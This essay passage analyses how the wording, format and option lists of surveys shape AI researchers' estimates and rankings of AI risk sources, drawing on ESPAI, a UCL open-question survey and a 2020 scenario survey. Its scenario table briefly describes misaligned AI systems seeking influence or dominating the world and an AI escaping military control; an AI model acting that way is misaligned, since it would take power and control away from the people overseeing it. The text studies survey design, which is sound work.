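The published results can't rule out other explanations. Some respondents may have read the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction would be if people were unable to control advanced AI. Those respondents would be right to give a higher number. Besides naming different causes, the two questions also describe AI differently. "Future AI advances" could suggest something as minor as a slightly better chatbot next year, whereas "future advanced AI systems" suggests something much more powerful.

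It is also possible that the higher number is more accurate. A researcher who had never thought about loss of control before reading the question may have good reason to raise their estimate. In that case, the people who answered the general question gave estimates that were too low, because it didn't mention a cause they would have found plausible. Support theory explains why the two answers differ but doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

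A split-ballot test could narrow this down. One group would get the general question, a second would get the same question with loss of control named as the cause, and a third would get it with misuse named instead. If both versions that name a cause drew higher probabilities than the general question, naming any cause would probably be enough to raise the answers. If only the loss of control version did, its wording or content would be the likelier explanation.

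### AI researchers and the timing questions

Question format affects the answers even of AI researchers, who have more training in mathematics than most people. In ESPAI's timing questions, giving respondents fixed years instead of fixed probabilities raised the forecast for all tasks from 17 years to 34. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight in the combined forecast.

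The 2023 forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations, 2047 and 2116, differ by almost seventy years, which is odd because an occupation consists largely of tasks. Portfolio's figures for 2024 still leave a gap of 56 years. But the questions differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Before respondents forecast when all occupations would be automated, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues think that considering these examples may have led respondents to forecast a later date. If so, details can make an event seem less likely as well as more likely, depending on whether they bring to mind obstacles to it or ways it could happen.

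Format matters less for comparisons over time, as long as it stays the same. Respondents did bring their expectations forward between 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts for all tasks, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### Lightning strikes and a factor of a million

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest known effect of format on AI risk estimates. The researchers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. In one, according to Grace's description in the AI Impacts FAQ, the graduates first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". Their estimates were lower than those from the other format by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn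 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

The examples and the form of the answer changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The lightning example suggests that the right answer is close to the odds of a rare event. Mentioning the chance of dying of heart disease instead might have raised the estimates. The form of the answer also makes some numbers easier to give than others. To go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, a respondent only has to type three more zeros, but in a percentage box they have to work out that the answer is 0.0001. However, there is no natural way to write 70% as "1-in-X".

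If this effect carried over to AI researchers, the ESPAI figures could be far too high. Grace replied to this worry in the same FAQ in October 2025. She writes that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She also finds it unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% would mean if 5% stood for a tiny chance. She adds that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, yet in ESPAI they give similar or somewhat higher numbers than everyone else. Finally, she knew of only one study that had found such an effect, and even if others found it too, it would still be unclear which format gives more reliable answers.

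Her argument about whole numbers works well against the idea that respondents round a tiny number up, but less well if they have no number in mind until the format suggests one. A respondent who thinks "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" could write 5% in a percentage box and 1 in 100,000 after reading about lightning, without rounding anything. The argument about people who have thought a lot about AI risk is weaker still, since many of them may have done so because they considered the risk high.

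A forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 is better evidence for her side. Grace and colleagues cite its median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The tournament's question was narrower than ESPAI's, since it left out disempowerment and had a time limit, so we would expect somewhat lower figures. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, far above 1 in 20 million, so people who are used to small probabilities don't necessarily give tiny ones for AI. Still, the AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', so the tournament gives little reason to trust the exact figure of 5%.

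More recent uses of the ESPAI question don't settle the matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using a version of the general question that offered ranges instead of a blank for a number. The median answer before the event was 40–60%, compared with 5% in ESPAI 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, the wording differed slightly, and more than two years had passed, so the ranges could have had a large effect or none. A real replication would randomly give AI researchers one of four versions of the question, with or without the examples and with either ranges or a blank.

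The size of this effect matters less for a ranking than for the estimates. If a format divides the probability of every risk source by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. But formats also differ in how well they separate small numbers. Suppose a respondent puts extinction through misuse at 1 in 1,000 and extinction through an accident at 1 in 100,000. Both round to 0% in whole percentages, while the "1-in-X" format shows misuse as a hundred times more likely. Grace suspects that many of ESPAI's answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this makes no difference to the median and very little to the mean, but it could matter a lot when comparing several unlikely causes.

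### What a probability question about risk sources must specify

The event needs a definition that doesn't favour one source by accident. ESPAI's phrase covers both extinction and severe disempowerment, and in the FAQ Grace notes that the two may bring different causes to mind. An engineered virus could kill everyone but is unlikely to cause permanent disempowerment, while gradual automation could permanently disempower people but is unlikely to kill everyone. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues describe, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The words "decisions made by AI" exclude most misuse. Because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, people who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 50% may both agree.

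*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, gives more definite examples of a catastrophe: more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. But a single bad hurricane season can cost $100 billion, so a risk that mainly does economic damage can count as catastrophic much more easily than one that mainly kills people. A ranking of such probabilities is therefore weak evidence of which risk is most likely to cause mass deaths.

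Respondents also need to know what period the question covers. In ESPAI 2023, the mean fell by only 1.8 percentage points when the question covered the next hundred years instead of all time. Respondents may expect most of the danger within a century, which would fit their forecasts of when machines will outperform people, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. A surveyor could check by asking some respondents about ten years and others about fifty. If they are paying attention to the limit, the two groups' answers should differ considerably.

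The conditions respondents assume can affect their answers even more. The Delphi experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual, but only five did if the world adopted pragmatic safety measures. If a question doesn't state the conditions, one respondent may assume strict regulation and another none, so their answers can differ even if they agree about how dangerous the technology is.

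Finally, a surveyor has to decide whether the answers must add up to 100%. The Delphi probabilities didn't have to, because several of the 24 risks could cause a catastrophe in the same five years. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance, the experts should expect about two catastrophes by 2030 (18 × 0.1 = 1.8), or somewhat fewer if one event can count under several risks. Asking how many catastrophes they expect in total would show whether they do.

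One ESPAI 2023 question asked respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would exist one day, and to divide 100% between five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below the means of 14% to 19% for the extinction questions, although largely the same people answered both. This is surprising, since "extremely bad" sounds broader than extinction and the assumption of very capable machines should raise the risk. Having to leave room for four other outcomes may have lowered the answers, and the list of outcomes can itself influence how people divide their 100%. Some respondents may also think that humanity could permanently lose power without the result being extremely bad.

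When comparing risk sources, it is safer to ask about the total risk first and its causes afterwards. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used this order with 241 AI language models, which answered the general ESPAI question and then picked the most likely main cause from four categories. Their answers aren't evidence of what researchers believe, but the same design would work with people. It would work better if respondents divided 100 points among the causes, because a single pick doesn't show whether someone was certain or torn between, say, misuse and misalignment.

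Such a question could read: "What is the chance that AI will cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity before 2056? Assume that governments and companies take no safety measures beyond today's." Respondents would answer in percent, with decimals allowed, and then read: "Suppose that this has happened. Divide 100 points between misuse, misalignment, accident and structural risk, according to how likely each is to have been the main cause." Multiplying the first answer by each source's share of the points gives a probability for that source, which can't exceed the first answer.

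The surveyor should do this multiplication for each respondent before averaging. In this invented example, three people answer, and the list has only two sources.

| | Total risk | Share for misalignment | Share for misuse | Chance through misalignment | Chance through misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 40% | 80% | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| Ben | 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Chloe | 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
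| Average | 14% | 33% | **67%** | **10.7%** | 3.3% |

Misuse leads by two to one in the average shares, but misalignment leads by more than three to one in the average probabilities. The shares count everyone's view of the cause equally, even if they think the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen. The average probabilities depend almost entirely on Ana's answers. The median probability is 0.9% for misuse and 0.1% for misalignment, so misuse ranks first again. When answers are as spread out as ESPAI's, a few very worried people can determine which source has the highest mean, so a surveyor should publish the median as well.

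## Listed scenarios or answers in the respondent's own words

When a survey uses concern ratings or probability estimates, the surveyor chooses which dangers to include. An open question lets respondents name their own, which can produce a very different ranking. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and gave them an empty text box. Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote something in it.

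### What the researchers wrote

The team sorted the answers into categories, which it calls codes. The table shows the four most common codes, then four about advanced AI or a loss of human control.

| Code | What it covers | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content spread by AI | 8.8% |
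| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers or reducing job opportunities | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI fits human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

Malicious use ranks first, but only about 11% of the answers have that code. Its lead over "misuse" is 0.7 percentage points, or about 26 people, which chance could easily explain. AI researchers had no widely shared worry in the summer of 2024, but open questions can produce a clear winner when people do share one. Kathy Frankovic, writing as director of surveys at CBS News, described a poll in which 31% of Americans named the war in Iraq as the country's most important problem, while no other issue reached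 10%.

The open question also drew worries that a surveyor might not think to list. About 5.4% of the answers concerned the public misunderstanding AI and 5.1% concerned hype, both more common than existential risk. Another 1.0% of respondents worried that progress in AI might stall. None of the eleven ESPAI scenarios covers any of these worries.

### How the coding decides the winner

O'Donovan and colleagues first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes. After discussing these, the team settled on 51, including one for answers that fit nowhere else, and sorted all the answers by hand, giving each up to three codes. Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that hand coding caught nuances the software could miss, but that subjective judgement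 shaped the categories. The team doesn't report how often a second coder would have chosen the same codes. This matters because moving only fourteen answers from "malicious use" to "misuse" would reverse the order of the top two.

The ranking also depends on how many codes a coder uses for each worry. If a coder splits one worry into four codes, a worry with a single code can rank higher even if fewer people have it. Existential risk is sixteenth in the full table, but it overlaps in meaning with alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment. Together the four come to at most 10.4% (4.0 + 3.4 + 2.0 + 1.0), so a single code for all of them could have ranked level with malicious use. But malicious use and misuse together come to at most 20.5%, and merging those two as well would put them far ahead again.

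These sums are upper limits, because someone who wrote about both misaligned AI and extinction may count under two codes. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer has nearly 1.4 codes. The true share of respondents with at least one of the four codes on advanced AI could be from 4.0%, if everyone with one of the smaller codes also had the largest, to 10.4%, if nobody had more than one.

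O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Adding the shares for those four codes gives 26.8%, about two points too high, because some answers received more than one code. The codes on advanced AI could overlap more, since the sample answer for existential risk, "rogue AI taking over, human extinction", is also a worry about control.

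Comparing the UCL answers with a ranking of risk sources requires assigning each code to a source. The table below does this for the larger codes and a few small ones, and every figure in it is an upper limit.

| Risk source | Codes counted | "Misuse" counted as accident | "Misuse" counted as misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Malicious use, misinformation, manipulation, fraud | 22.2% | **32.1%** |
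| Accident | Bias, performance, overuse, uncritical use | **24.7%** | 14.8% |
| Structural risk | Jobs, general societal impacts, power concentration, inequality | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Misalignment | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, disempowerment | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Whether accident or misuse comes first depends only on how the code "misuse" is counted, because it seems to mix careless use with crime. Karanam says that few of the respondents who wrote about misuse gave a specific case, which left their meaning ambiguous. The real split must lie between the two columns, but the published table isn't detailed enough to determine it.

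Structural risk can also rank first. Adding the codes for profit-driven development (3.2%) and tech companies (2.1%) raises it to 25.3%, just ahead of accident in the first column. The disempowerment code could also move from misalignment to structural risk, because its definition mentions only automation.

Only misalignment's last place seems secure. Adding the code "safety", for unspecified fears that AI is unsafe, raises misalignment to at most 12.0%, still below the other three sources in both columns. This isn't strict proof, because it compares upper limits, but the overlap in the other groups would have to be very large to change the result.

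### The same researchers with a list in front of them

The same researchers also selected harms from a preset list. O'Donovan and colleagues took that question from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) to compare researchers with the public. The table compares the researchers' shares, as given in Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), with the public's shares and the closest codes from the open question.

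| Harm on the list | Researchers who ticked it | UK public who ticked it | Closest codes in the researchers' own words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False news or information | **77%** | 68% | Misinformation 8.8% |
| Personal data used without consent | 65% | **72%** | Privacy 4.0%, training data 1.1% |
| Cybercrime | 59% | 60% | Security 1.2%, fraud 0.9% |
| Less social interaction | 47% | Not in the top three | General societal impacts 5.2% |

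Nearly nine times as many researchers ticked false news as wrote about misinformation. Much of this gap is because they could tick several harms but were asked to write about only one. The four shares for researchers add up to 248%, so the average respondent ticked about 2.5 of these four harms. Limiting them to one tick would have lowered every share, perhaps by different amounts.

The ratio is largest for cybercrime, at 28 or more: 59% ticked it on the list, while at most 2.1% wrote an answer that fell under the two closest codes. Some of the missing answers may be coded as malicious use, since someone afraid of hackers could well write "criminals". But hardly anyone would also deny that cybercrime is a risk when shown it on a list, and few would think of it as their greatest worry about AI.

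The same three harms topped the list for both researchers and the public, in a slightly different order, which O'Donovan and colleagues call a surprising convergence. The two groups agreed much less about whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought they do, compared with 28% of the public.

The convergence may be partly due to the list, since both groups chose from the same items and neither could rank a harm first if it wasn't among them. In another British government survey from the summer of 2023, *Public attitudes to data and AI tracker survey wave 3*, the public's main concerns about AI were job displacement and the loss of skills, neither of which is in the top three in the ONS survey. The ONS also asked about "your life", while the UCL team asked about "people's lives", so a researcher who feels safe from scams could still tick cybercrime because it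 threatens other people. O'Donovan and colleagues add that their sample was global while the public survey was British, although researchers based in the UK gave broadly similar answers to the rest. Giving members of the public the same free-text box would be a better test of the convergence.

### What split-ballot tests have found

On other subjects, survey researchers have compared open and listed questions in split-ballot tests.

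| Test | Answer | Open question | Listed question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schuman and Presser, 1977 | Crime is the country's most important problem | 16% | 35% |
| Schuman and Presser, 1977 | Energy shortages are (not on the list) | About 20% | About 1% |
| Schuman and Scott, 1987 | One of four rarely mentioned problems is | 2% | 60% |
| Schuman and Scott, 1987 | The computer is the most important event or change of the past 50 years | 1% | 30% |
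| Pew, 2004 | Moral values mattered most in my vote | 14% | 27% |
| Pew, 2008 | The economy mattered most in my vote | 35% | 58% |

Schuman and Presser describe the earliest of these tests in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Their list of national problems left out energy, but a very cold winter then led to fuel shortages just before the interviews. About a fifth of the respondents who answered in their own words named the shortages, compared with hardly any of those who were given the list.

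In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Scott asked Americans for the country's most important problem and deliberately listed four that few people volunteer: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. Respondents could name a different problem, but most didn't, and 32% chose public schools. Only about 1% of the group asked without a list named that problem. When Schuman and Scott asked about the most important events and changes of the past half-century, the computer ranked first with a list, ahead of the Second World War, and close to the bottom without one.

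After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked Americans which one issue had mattered most to their vote, giving some a list of five issues and others an open question. The economy came first in both versions, though its share differed. Only 8% of the people with the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, while 43% of those with the open question named something other than those five issues. Respondents to ESPAI 2023 were similarly reluctant to go beyond a list, since only 115 of the 1,345 people who rated its scenarios added a danger of their own.

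The top answer did change with the question format in a Pew survey after the 2004 election. According to the blog Mystery Pollster (2004), Pew gave half its respondents the same list of seven issues as the national exit poll, and moral values came first, which supported a popular explanation for George W. Bush's win. When the other half answered in their own words, the war in Iraq came first.

The format seems to matter less when one issue dominates. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* reports that in 2012 the economy led whether voters rated a list or answered freely. AI risk looks much more like the 2004 election, because the top UCL codes are so close together. The computer example also suggests that a danger few people volunteer can still rank first once it is on a list.

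The usual explanation is that open answers show what comes to mind first, while listed answers show what people endorse once reminded of it. But even an open question doesn't measure importance alone, because people also have to decide what sort of answer the surveyor wants. Someone asked about problems "facing the country" may not count crime, which they see as a local matter, until it appears on a list.

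Some evidence suggests that open answers are more than the first words that come to mind. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, concluded from an experiment that, on balance, they reflect people's important concerns. An older worry is that open questions favour articulate people. In Geer's earlier study, *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988), almost everyone answered, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to respond. Geer studied Americans answering questions about politics, while the UCL respondents came from 92 countries and could answer only in English. Ticking "cybercrime" is easier in a second language than explaining a worry about alignment, and some of the 542 people who left the box empty may have had a worry they didn't have the patience to write down.

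A split-ballot test can show that two versions of a question get different answers, but it usually can't show which version is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that opinions, unlike facts, have no outside record to check them against. Nobody seems to have published a split-ballot test of open and listed questions with AI researchers, so we don't have a good measure of how much the format changes their answers about AI risk.

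### The dispute over the 3%

O'Donovan and colleagues write in their abstract that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". They present this as a correction to the attention such risks get in the media and policy. Yet about half of the researchers in ESPAI 2023 put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

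The two results are compatible. If the 3,718 people who answered the open question held the same views as ESPAI's respondents, 47% of them, or about 1,750 people, would have given a chance of at least 10% on the general extinction question. Only about 126 answers have the code for existential risk, so more than nine in ten of those 1,750 people would have written about something else. The four codes on advanced AI together cover at most 387 people, so even counting all four, more than three quarters of the 1,750 would have written about other topics.

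That may sound odd, but there are several ordinary reasons for it. A researcher can think that extinction has a 10% chance of happening one day and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. The number may also express doubt more than fear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. (It adds that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane.)

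Another reason is that extinction is an outcome, while many of the UCL codes describe causes. A person who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a deadly virus could write "bad actors", and the coder couldn't tell that they had extinction in mind. The 3.4% therefore leaves out anyone who feared extinction but mentioned only a cause.

ESPAI has some evidence that people who would not volunteer extinction as a worry still give it a substantial probability. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. It reports that those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as everyone else. These respondents would presumably be unlikely to name extinction as their greatest worry. The result also supports a criticism of the probabilities, since people who can't remember ever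 thinking about the subject may have made up a number on the spot.

The claim that "only 3% prioritise existential risks" overstates the result, because the question was about worry. Someone may worry most about losing their job but still want the government to put preventing extinction first. In the article's title, Karanam asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not". That goes even further, because naming one worry doesn't show a lack of concern about the others. Only 1.4% of the answers said that nothing about AI worried the respondent. In the text, Karanam is more careful and says that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

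Citing the ESPAI probabilities as proof that researchers worry mainly about extinction is the opposite mistake. AI Impacts acknowledges that, anecdotally, researchers commonly express more concern about other issues, and false information ranks first in its own concern ratings. The UCL answers are consistent with this, since even with generous coding, few researchers thought of extinction first.

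That may have changed since 2024. Open answers can follow the news closely, as the fuel shortages of 1977 show, and Tech Brew notes that the UCL team collected its answers before reasoning models arrived. Axios describes warnings of catastrophe spreading far beyond the labs by September 2026. If O'Donovan and colleagues asked the same question again, I would expect a larger share of researchers to name existential risk, even among those whose estimate of its probability hadn't changed.

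### The case each team makes for its format

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question to see how varied researchers' worries are. They object that a question about the chance of extinction does not let respondents describe the risk in other terms. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a related complaint about ESPAI. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined to take part after finding that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. He argues that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

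The split-ballot tests give this complaint some support. If including public schools in a list can raise their share of answers from 1% to 32%, asking about extinction can presumably make it seem more worth considering. But a respondent who finds the idea absurd can still answer 0%, whereas Schuman and Scott's respondents had to pick something.

AI Impacts replies that half of its respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Its main argument for asking directly is that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a direct question can test that claim far better than an open one. AI Impacts also argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology, so it is better to make the guesses of many informed people public.

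Each team is right about what its own format can measure. Surveyors should use an open question to learn which dangers researchers think of unprompted, but they have to name a particular danger to learn how seriously researchers take it.

A survey can include both a list of scenarios and an open question, as long as the open question comes first, so that the list can't suggest answers to it. The open question could be, "What is the worst thing that you think AI could realistically cause, and how would it come about?" This would separate outcomes from causes, so that a fear of engineered viruses is no longer recorded only as "malicious use". Two people should code every answer without seeing each other's choices, using categories fixed in advance, and the team should publish how often they agreed. It should also publish the codes for each anonymised answer, so that readers can merge categories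 without counting anyone twice.

Open answers can also improve the list. Schuman and Presser first asked people what they want most in a job using a list of options from earlier surveys. More than half of the answers to the open version of the question didn't fit any of those options. After they rebuilt the list from the open answers, the results of the two formats were much closer.

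## Which options the list contains and in what order

Surveyors who build a list from people's own answers still have to decide how many entries each risk source gets and which entry comes first, and both decisions can change the ranking.

### How many entries each source gets

Of the eleven scenarios in ESPAI 2023, four are purely structural, two are misuse, two are misalignment, one is accident, and two fit two sources each. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion could be misuse or misalignment, and authoritarian control is both misuse and structural risk. The table below uses each scenario's position in Grace and colleagues' chart, which is sorted by "extreme" concern. The left half leaves out the two shared scenarios, and the right half counts each under both of its sources.

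| Risk source | Entries of its own | Best place | Average place | Entries including shared ones | Best place | Average place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 2 | **1** | **3.0** | 4 | **1** | **2.8** |
| Misalignment | 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Accident | 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 1 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Structural risk | 4 | 4 | 8.0 | 5 | 3 | 7.0 |

Misuse ranks first by every measure. The number of entries can't explain this, because structural risk has more. The order of the other sources is much less certain. Structural risk ranks second if we take each source's best entry and leave out entries shared between sources, but last if we include shared entries and average the ranks. Misalignment and accident also range from second place to last place.

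A source with more entries on the list has more chances for one of them to rank first. If the order of the eleven scenarios were random, one of the four purely structural scenarios would come first 36% of the time, and the single accident scenario 9% of the time. Real rankings aren't random, but some descriptions happen to be more striking than others, and a source with four descriptions is more likely to have a striking one than a source with one.

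Averaging removes this advantage, but a source's mildest entry can lower its average rank. The scenario in which people struggle to find meaning after near-full automation came last. Without it, the average rank of the purely structural scenarios would improve from 8 to 7, without anyone being more worried about structural risk.

The only accident option in the list is about biased AI, with discrimination in hiring as the example. Respondents who worried about a wrong diagnosis or a failing power grid had no option for those risks except "other". The bias option's sixth place therefore shows what researchers thought of bias rather than accidents in general.

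Surveyors can also merge entries by counting the people who are extremely concerned about at least one scenario from a source. This favours sources with more scenarios on the list. Suppose that 35% of respondents are extremely concerned about the only accident scenario, and 20% about each of four structural ones. If the same people are extremely concerned about all four, the merged figure for structural risk is still 20%. If the four answers are independent, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and if nobody is extremely concerned about more than one, it is 80%. The published percentages don't show which case is closest, but each respondent's answers would.

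When respondents can choose only one danger, splitting a danger into several entries can lower its rank. Suppose 60 out of 100 people worry most about misuse and 40 about misalignment. If the survey lists misuse by terrorists and misuse by governments separately, the 60 may split into 30 and 30, and misalignment comes first with 40.

Entries can also overlap. In the Delphi study of 272 experts, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics had the highest mean severity, both at 3.49 out of 5, and weapons and cyberattacks were also in the top five. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes in a footnote that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The definition of dangerous capabilities also includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and system failures, so the entry can't be assigned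 to a single risk source.

### The 2020 scenario survey

The make-up of the list matters even more when respondents have to divide a fixed total between its entries. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used this format in August 2020. Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they invited, 75 responded (56%). Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they gave the probability that each of these scenarios had happened:

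| Scenario | What happens | Risk source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misalignment |
| Influence-seeking | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and people die out or permanently lose all influence | Misalignment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Misalignment |
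| War | Developments in AI make a war between people worse, and the war causes the catastrophe | Misuse and structural |
| Misuse | People misuse AI on purpose, outside such a war | Misuse |
| Other | Anything else | Any |

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". (The means don't have to add up to 100%, because the surveyors told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.)

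Individual answers were much further apart than these averages. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents weren't confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (completely certain).

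*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that no risk source clearly ranked first. People in government and policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while people in technical work were more concerned about failures to give AI the right goals. These differences were only about five percentage points, roughly 10% versus 15%.

But misalignment ranks first if we group the scenarios by risk source. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three misalignment scenarios, far more than to war or misuse. The grouped and ungrouped rankings are both correct, and the choice between them depends on whether we see the three scenarios as separate dangers or as versions of one.

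The surveyors list the overlap between scenarios as a limitation. They tried to prevent it with exclusions, for example by leaving wars out of "misuse". But if an army started a war by releasing an AI system that then escaped its control, respondents would have to decide whether to count that as war or misalignment. The survey also defined the catastrophe very broadly, as any that people could have avoided by handling AI differently. This technically includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented. The surveyors agreed that the definition was unclear on this point, but doubted that many respondents had thought of such a case.

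### The pull towards equal shares

The format could also have produced the near-equal averages. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that when people assign probabilities to the entries on a list, their answers lean towards equal shares, a bias called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by treating all the entries as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

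The wording of a question can have a similar effect without any list. People asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 1/2. They may instead think of seven days and start from 1/7 if asked how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday. In an experiment published by Fox and Rottenstreich in 2003, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% with a yes-or-no wording and 23% with a wording that brought all the candidates to mind.

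In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. They found partition dependence again in most of the tests, including the one about the job candidate, but the effects were weaker. One of the judgement questions and an experiment on choices between bets didn't consistently support it. The bias therefore seems real, but surveyors shouldn't assume it is always as large as in the original experiments.

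People rarely notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. One group of experienced mechanics saw seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Another group saw the same diagram without three of the branches. Failures from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems", but that branch grew by only about half as much as it should have. *Fault Trees* also found that people judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two separate branches.

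In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons why "all other" gets too small a share. People may not think of the missing causes, they may count them under one of the listed branches, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Fox and Clemen argue that explanations of this kind can't fully account for partition dependence, so a separate bias towards equal shares may also contribute.

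We can describe that pull with a simple formula. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this type, in which a judgement combines the support for an event with a prior belief that treats all the possibilities alike. A version for a list with n entries is

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n,

where w is the strength of the pull. At w = 0, people report exactly what they believe, and at w = 1, they divide the total equally.

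In this invented example, w is 0.5 and everyone has the same beliefs. With five entries, the pull is towards 20% each. The surveyor then splits misuse into misuse by terrorists and misuse by governments, which respondents consider equally likely. The list now has six entries, and the pull is towards 16.7% each.

| Risk source | Belief | Answer with five entries | Answer with misuse split in two |
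| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment | **34%** | **27%** | 25.3% |
| Misuse | 30% | 25% | **31.7%** (15.8% + 15.8%) |
| Structural risk | 20% | 20% | 18.3% |
| Accident | 6% | 13% | 11.3% |
| Other | 10% | 15% | 13.3% |

The split moves misuse from second place to first, although nobody has changed their mind. A pull of about a fifth would be enough, because the beliefs are so close. If the surveyor published the two misuse entries without adding them up, misalignment would appear to lead by seven points, with structural risk second. A journalist could use the same answers to report either that experts fear misuse most or that misalignment is clearly ahead.

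### Did the researchers in 2020 believe in equal shares?

At first sight, the 2020 results look like strong evidence of partition dependence. An equal division among six options would give each 16.7%, and the means for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50%, exactly what an equal division would give them. Respondents' low confidence is also consistent with this, since people with little knowledge are more likely to stay near equal shares.

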